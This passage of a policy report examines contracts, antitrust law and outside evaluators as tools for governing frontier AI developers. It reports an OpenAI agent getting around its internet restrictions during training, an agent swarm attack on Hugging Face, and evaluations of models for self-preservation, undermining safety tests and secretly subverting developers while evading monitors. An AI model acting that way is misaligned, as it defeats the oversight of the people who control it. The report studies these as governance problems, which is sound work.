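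These powers could supply the information that outsiders lack about most pledges. The FTC could compare a public claim about secure testing with internal messages from the same week, and check the company's account against METR's records. Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The FTC could use this provision against careless containment even if a company had promised nothing.

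Many investigations end without a case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors, AI Central reports, so he might be skeptical of their promises. But he is also one of four officials who lead the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal policy so that America keeps its lead in AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Ferguson may therefore have to decide whether to sue companies whose success he is also supposed to promote.

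## Contracts that developers already have with one another

If a company drops a contractual promise without the other party's consent, that party may sue, whereas the company can drop a public pledge by announcing that it has changed its mind. Frontier developers already license models to one another, sell each other computing power, exchange warnings about attacks and have occasionally tested each other's systems. The terms they have published mostly divide money and control, and the few that concern safety are vague.

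### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights to its technology. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licenses would not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached it. The 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

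This gave the public some indirect protection. If OpenAI built such a system, a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit humanity would control it, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have no claim to it. But the clause didn't require anyone to test the system or hold it back. It also gave the two companies opposite interests, since OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft by declaring AGI early and Microsoft gained from every delay.

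A judge would have struggled to decide whether a system outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on something closer to an accounting test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum it owed its earliest investors. This test is easier to verify, though the two companies could still argue over what a system "could" earn. It is nearly useless as a measure of danger, because a model might help someone build a biological weapon long before it earned $100 billion.

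Outsiders learned about these terms late and partly by accident. The profit test came out in December 2024 through documents OpenAI had given investors, and the 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

### The expert panel

In October 2025, as part of a wider restructuring, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. The panel would verify whether OpenAI had built AGI, not whether the system was safe. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was still unclear how the panel would work and which definition of AGI it would use.

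On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had just announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months later, the companies amended their contract rather than going to court, much as the manufacturers Macaulay studied would have done.

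| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for software developers only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | Any cloud provider, but products normally reach Azure first |

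OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of changes, which describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* agreed. They are probably right about the commercially important terms, but the panel may still have a small role. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and the April announcement doesn't mention those rights.

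According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Few legislatures could revise a law that often, so contracts have an advantage when the technology changes quickly. But the public also lost whatever protection the AGI clause had given it, and nobody outside the two companies had to approve the change.

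### Safety terms in the partnership

The October 2025 announcement contains one explicit safety term. Microsoft's rights extend to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. The April announcement does not repeat the phrase.

Two other terms from 2025 could make AI development safer, though both may have commercial purposes. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone declares that it has been achieved, its models are subject to limits on computing power. These limits had no effect at the time because they were far above what developers were using to train leading models. OpenAI may also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet certain "capability criteria". These criteria could keep OpenAI from releasing dangerous models or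 from giving away what Microsoft sells.

Microsoft and OpenAI came closer to real oversight with a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a document for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Any model that reached a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on went to the board for review before its first release. Their staff recorded the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then separately reviewed the products it built on them.

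The board let Microsoft, whose own reputation was at stake, see a model before its public release. However, Microsoft did not say that the board could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and the announcements of 2025 and 2026 don't mention the board. OpenAI's *Our structure* assigns safety oversight to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Microsoft's contract did not create that committee.

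Microsoft would also have financial reasons both for and against stopping a release. Its stake in OpenAI, about 27%, was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025. If a long safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion. A serious accident could cost it more, but only if the accident happened and people traced it to the model.

### Warnings among competitors

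The Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement on sharing safety information in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model past its safeguards
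- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting without human control

The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* calls the agreement voluntary and says that it "enables" members to share. If Developer A discovers a jailbreak that works on every member's models and does not tell the other members, it has not broken the agreement.

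The binding terms apply to the member that receives the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If one member tells another about a jailbreak, the recipient can use the information to strengthen its own model, but not to win the other member's customers. The Forum also says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't describe a penalty for a member that misuses what it learns.

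Members have some reason to share anyway. Sending a warning takes little effort, and the developer that sends it may need one from another member next month. Confidentiality also protects the public, because criminals would find a collection of working jailbreaks very useful. The incentive to share is probably weakest for dangerous capabilities, since a developer that tells rivals about a surprising new one also reveals how far ahead it is.

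The Forum reports that members have shared jailbreak collections and safety protocols, and that this led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The results are encouraging, but the Forum is reporting on its own members and hasn't said how many warnings they exchanged or what they fixed.

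Governments learn nothing from the agreement unless a member chooses to tell them. The Forum thinks that near misses and other early warnings mostly belong in voluntary channels like this one. It also argues that sharing information with other members should not trigger a duty to report it to the authorities, because companies would then share less. That worry is reasonable for minor faults, but in a serious event the Forum's approach would allow six competitors to know about a danger while the government did not. The recommendation also comes from the companies that would have to report.

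The attack on Hugging Face illustrates another gap. Members may share information about loss of control over a model's actions, but Hugging Face is not a member, so even a prompt warning through the Forum would not have reached it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, two of the Forum's members, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further, and each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. They published their results on the same day in August (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*; OpenAI, 2025). The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can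 We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both companies relaxed some of the models' usual external safeguards to show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. They found o3 and o4-mini at least as well-behaved overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly on misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies deserve credit for publishing findings that favored or embarrassed a rival.

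Reciprocal access solves part of the problem that A and B faced in their four-week testing agreement, where neither could see the other's safety work. Each company has expert testers, and each can stop cooperating if the other restricts access or writes an unfair report. But the agreement was a one-time pilot on models that customers were already using, so the results came too late to delay a release. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results. An agreement to test unreleased models would be more useful but much harder to negotiate, because each company would be showing its next product to a competitor.

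### Access to Mythos and the threat of losing it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses the model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* says that members also share sensitive technical information and good practices, and that the arrangement may raise antitrust problems.

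A developer that grants access to a model for a particular purpose can reserve the right to end that access if the user does something else. Suppose a consortium member could earn $5 million by using the model to break into a competitor's systems. The developer's provable loss might be only $200,000 in extra security work, so a suit for damages would not deter the member even if the developer always won. But if continued access is worth $50 million to the member, the expected loss from being cut off would exceed the gain as long as the developer caught more than one such breach in ten.

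Withdrawing access also lets the developer act the same day, without a judge and without waiting for anyone to be hurt. If the contract allows suspension on reasonable suspicion, the developer doesn't have to prove misuse first, which matters when the evidence is on the user's computers. Cutting off a user during an attack may stop it, whereas damages can only compensate for the loss afterwards.

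The threat to cut off access works only while the user still needs it. A member that has already found hundreds of software flaws keeps that knowledge, and one that can switch to an equally capable model loses little. If the user has a copy of the weights, the developer may have no way to cut off access. Threats to withhold computing power have the same limit. Microsoft could once have put great pressure on OpenAI by threatening to restrict its computing power, but OpenAI can now buy it elsewhere.

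Anthropic can withdraw its model from a careless member, but a member that thinks Anthropic is careless can only leave and lose access to the model. A developer could also exclude a company for commercial reasons and call this a safety measure.

### Naming the public as beneficiary

Suppose Developer B licenses a model from Developer A and promises to keep A's safeguards on. B removes them to make its product faster, and a criminal uses the product to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $40 million. A loses $1 million because some customers leave. A can sue B for breach of contract, but only for the $1 million, and it may prefer to settle quietly with a good customer. The hospital has no claim under the contract and would have to sue in tort.

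A clause stating that the safeguards are "for the benefit of humanity" would probably not help the hospital. In the Rensselaer fire case, Cardozo rejected a claim based on a general benefit to the public. The contract would have to say something like "anyone injured because B removed the safeguards may sue B for breach of this agreement." The hospital could then claim its $40 million without showing that B was careless, but it would still have to prove that the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

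The clause has three weaknesses even in this form. A and B could usually delete it before the hospital had sued or relied on it. The hospital can hardly rely on a contract it has never seen, so the clause would have to be public. The clause would also do little before the attack, when the hospital has lost nothing and doesn't know that the safeguards are off.

Giving everyone a right to sue would also expose B to the almost unlimited liability that worried Cardozo. A single named beneficiary, such as a nonprofit or a state safety office, would be more practical. The contract could let the beneficiary inspect B's records, ask a judge to order B to restore the safeguards, and veto any change to these terms. That would solve both the secrecy and the lack of a plaintiff. But B would be letting an outsider sue it and getting nothing from that outsider in return, so it would probably agree only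 if a legislature, a major investor or A insisted.

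## A proposed agreement between rivals to slow down

None of these contracts does much to slow a developer down. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers slow down together. He gave two reasons. First, AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

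He did not want companies to stop training models. They would take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
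3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) pointed out that this step binds the company that promises it, while the other two would also bind its competitors.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies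 did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). None of the four agreed to a specific limit.

### Pauses without an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed some of their work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

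In September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals were using.

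On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that he described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a pledge, because the companies gave up something. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause for six months, and no developer did. But most of the 2026 pauses followed an accident in the company's own systems, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

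Anthropic has also started waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic's wait is therefore less than a quarter of what he wants for everyone. One would expect this from a company that bears all the disadvantages of waiting and gets only part of the benefit.

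### Drafting the contract

Anthropic had said in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already worked out a scheme for pausing in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. All the developers resume work once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

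A contract between Developers A and B could combine this scheme with Amodei's waiting period:

1. Neither company uses a restricted model to help build its successor, except for safety work.
2. A model becomes restricted when it completes half of an agreed set of hacking tasks without human help. The other company must then restrict any similar model of its own.
3. The restriction lasts at least 60 days and ends when an evaluator certifies that the agreed safeguards work. It lapses after 180 days unless both companies renew it.
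4. The evaluator has employee-like access to both companies and reports any breach to both.
5. Each company deposits money with a bank and loses it if an arbitrator finds a breach.

The first clause limits what a company does with a model internally. Musk's alternative, to limit only releases, would be easier to check, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in that test ran on an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The companies could also limit computing power, which is easier to measure, but a developer with better training methods can do more with the same computers. In November, Amodei said he preferred thresholds based on a model's capabilities.

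A restriction on internal use is hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The countries that signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had a similar problem. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A and B can verify a restriction on internal use only if they let an evaluator inside. As the repeated game showed, cooperation is also harder to sustain the longer a breach stays hidden.

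If A knows the tasks, it can game the trigger by training a model to complete only 49% of them, so the evaluator should choose tasks that neither company has seen. The companies are also likely to dispute the word "similar" in the second clause, because B will argue that its model is different whenever a pause would be expensive. To avoid this, the contract could have the evaluator run the same test on B's model.

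The third clause has to guard against misconduct by both A and B. Without an expiry date, B could delay A's restart by disputing A's safeguards while B catches up. But an expiry date also means A can wait 180 days without fixing anything. A shorter limit would protect A's business better but protect the public less.

### What a breach should cost

If A breaks the contract secretly, it gains time on its rival. Say that the gain is worth $2 billion and the evaluator detects half of all breaches. A deposit of D deters A only if the expected loss exceeds the gain:

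0.5 × D > $2 billion

The deposit therefore has to exceed $4 billion. If the evaluator caught only one breach in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion, so a good evaluator saves both companies a lot of money.

This calculation assumes that A keeps the $2 billion even when it is caught. If the contract also requires A to delete whatever it built during the breach, A has an even chance of gaining $2 billion and an even chance of losing the deposit, so any deposit above $2 billion is enough to deter cheating.

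Mistakes by the evaluator raise the required deposit again. If an honest company has a 5% chance of losing its deposit through a false accusation, cheating adds only 45 percentage points to the risk. Where A keeps its gain, the deposit must then exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.45, or about $4.4 billion, and an honest company's expected loss is about $220 million. The forfeited money should also go to a third party, such as a fund for safety research, so that B can't collect billions of dollars by accusing A.

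Ordinary damages would come too late. B would first have to discover the breach and prove its lost profit to a court, and by then A could have used the restricted model to build several more. With a deposit, A hands over the money before the slowdown starts, and B does not have to prove a loss for A to forfeit it.

However, a court may refuse to let the bank withhold A's deposit. American courts enforce an agreed payment for breach only if it is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss, allowing for the difficulty of proving that loss. They treat anything much larger as an unenforceable penalty. The $4 billion is based on A's gain and the chance of detection, not on B's loss. If B can show a loss of only $300 million, A will ask for most of its deposit back. B could answer that nobody can measure the loss from falling behind in this race. That is a decent argument, but it may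 not persuade a court to enforce such a large sum.

Courts also generally refuse to enforce an agreement that breaks the law, and this one might.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" but not unilateral decisions. OpenAI therefore raised little antitrust concern when it paused training by itself in August, whatever the effect on its customers. A and B have signed a contract, so a court would go straight to deciding how to judge it.

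Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, an approach known as the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts accept no justification for them.

A limit on development can look like a limit on output. If two oil companies agree to pump less, customers pay more for oil. If A and B agree to hold back their next models, customers wait longer for better ones and may pay more for the old ones. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court could well see a formal pause as a limit on output, and lawyers at Holland & Knight give a similar warning.

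Developers A and B would want a judge to weigh the effects of their agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court did so even though the agreement in that case limited output, because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA, the college sports association that had set the limit, still lost. A and B would find it harder to persuade a judge to weigh the effects, since each can build models without the other's agreement.

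Even then, a judge might not count safety in their favor. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing otherwise.

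Felstead thinks the result might be different with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider what happens if the company loses. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so customers who proved that a slowdown had cost them $1 billion would receive $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the agreement.

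The legal risk depends on the contract's design. The notice, inspections and deposit that make the contract work would also help a plaintiff prove that A and B had agreed to hold back their products. The companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the evaluator. Felstead considers that easier to defend, but A's failed test would still stop B's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement between A and B. The link between the rivals would be much weaker if a failed test stopped only the company that failed it. But then a company that admitted a danger would fall behind its rival, which is the problem the contract was supposed to solve.

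### What developers can already do together

Antitrust law is much more lenient when rivals share safety warnings than when they share release plans. If developer A tells developer B about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, both can improve their products and still compete for every customer. But B learns that it can take its time with its own release if A says it will release nothing before March.

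The Justice Department and the FTC made a similar distinction in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. They thought that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, unlike exchanges about prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement is a useful model for sharing information about AI threats but does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In 2015, Congress exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws.

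The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must weigh the effects of a qualifying project, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses, not triple. A and B could probably use this protection to develop safety tests together. The act would not protect their agreement to slow down, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

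The developers could also describe the contract to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department explains how it would treat the contract. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A favorable letter would make a federal lawsuit unlikely, but it would not stop customers or states from suing. The department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into whether to write new ones.

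Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg reported in mid-September that the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill, citing one unnamed person. Even if Congress passes it in that form, it will protect warnings but not A and B's slowdown.

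### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei wrote in a footnote to his September essay that some forms of coordination will need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

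Felstead supports a narrower approach, in which Congress could permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, provided the process is open, temporary and subject to review. He argues that companies avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a long antitrust case, and suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones.

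Most antitrust officials who have spoken publicly are skeptical of an exemption. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who thinks regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws deal with dangerous and untested products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

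Lehane disagrees with Amodei less than it seems. The talks he described appear to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement to slow development, and current law probably allows much of that cooperation. Kanter is persuasive about the same kind of cooperation, but neither he nor Lehane gives A and B much reason to think their contract would survive in court.

The harder disagreement is over whether companies should be able to make such a contract. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that developers may be sincere about slowing down and still benefit from it strategically. If A and B each postpone a $3 billion training run for six months while customers keep paying for their current models, both companies are better off even if the delay makes nobody safer.

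Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, noted that Amodei was worried about the race but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). This is fair evidence of mixed motives, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. A well-written exemption would not depend on anyone's motives. It could require a government official to attend the talks, ban any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year unless Congress renewed it.

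A statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Amodei has also moved toward legislation, which is mostly what his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is about. He wrote there that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

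### Rivals outside the agreement

A contract between A and B does not bind Developer C. If C is six months behind and A and B stop work completely for two months, their lead shrinks to four. Three such stops would erase the lead and put a developer that never agreed to any limit at the front. Pacing would reduce the lead by less than a complete stop would. An American statute could bind C if C were an American company like Meta, but it could do much less about a developer in China.

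A and B could add a clause that ends the slowdown when an outsider such as C comes within two months of them. But they would rarely know for certain how close C was, and either of them could use a rumor about C as an excuse to speed up again. The clause would also release them when the race was closest.

Amodei wants to slow American developers and make it harder for China to catch up, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. The New Indian Express contrasts this with a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players race for a prize that may not exist, and losing control can do more harm than winning does good. Depending on the size of the gap between the players, the prize and the danger, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other speeds up to overtake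 it.

The newspaper thinks Amodei is preparing for that last case with the wrong remedy. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The model's two players are imaginary, and export controls could still allow more time by keeping the real gap wide. But the result suggests that American developers would gain something by showing China what has gone wrong in their own systems. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could carry that kind of evidence if both governments choose to use it.

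## Outside evaluators, hired by contract or licensed by the state

The slowdown contract between Developers A and B would fail without an evaluator inside both companies. A developer can hire an evaluator on terms the two negotiate, as OpenAI did in November 2026. A legislature can instead license evaluators and require developers to use them. California, Illinois and Congress have each taken up part of that idea.

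### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on November 16, the day California sued it. In September, Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the accord's milestones, the company is due to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

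| Evaluator | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
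| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Most of these details come from the companies' announcements, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI will give Apollo unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, training data and records of suspicious behavior.

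OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, to particular models and to set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but not because the information looks bad. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorized, although Apollo can suggest names.

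The publication terms are stricter for information from employees than for Apollo's own findings. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, and Apollo can then tell readers how much the removal matters.

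METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, had accepted worse terms that summer. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, with an escort and devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

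Neither ITPro nor thezvi mentions who can end an agreement early, what happens if OpenAI breaks one, or what OpenAI pays the four organizations. These terms matter because an evaluator that OpenAI can dismiss at a week's notice has less freedom than one with a guaranteed four months. Payment may matter less for METR, which has said in the past that it takes no fees from developers for its evaluations, but METR still needs developers to give it access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

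### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise, and thezvi agrees. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and they will stay for weeks or months. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, including internal incidents, but got one training run. Nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though that check is probably the most useful thing an outsider with employee-like access could do.

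The fired researchers have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support what they say. OpenAI has some good reasons for caution, since an outsider who can read everything could take secrets to a rival or become a target for thieves. It also describes these agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The agreements are reasonable pilots, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

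If OpenAI withheld a model from Apollo, Apollo would lose too little money to justify a lawsuit, so its practical remedy would be to report the refusal.

Government evaluators have the same difficulty when they depend on a developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix.

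It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its own pledge. Agreeing on who may read which messages is harder than endorsing a principle.

### Private regulators with public licenses

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a model helping to cause a disaster.
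2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators and revokes the licenses of those that fail.

Legislators would not have to know how to test a model. If a private regulator invented a test that found the same dangers in two days instead of three weeks, developers would have a reason to hire it and its competitors would have to improve, all without a change in the law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

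Recent American bills call the private regulators independent verification organizations. This report's term for them is licensed verifiers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy writer Dean Ball, proposes voluntary certification of AI developers by authorized private bodies. Certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer would presumably seek certification if it expected it to cost less than the lawsuits it avoided.

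Part of that saving comes at someone else's expense. If the model in the earlier hospital example had been certified, the hospital might recover none of its $40 million from the developer. On Shavell's reasoning, the public would lose least from this protection in the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for those anyway. For smaller harms, the protection would remove much of a developer's reason to exceed the minimum standard.

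### What California enacted

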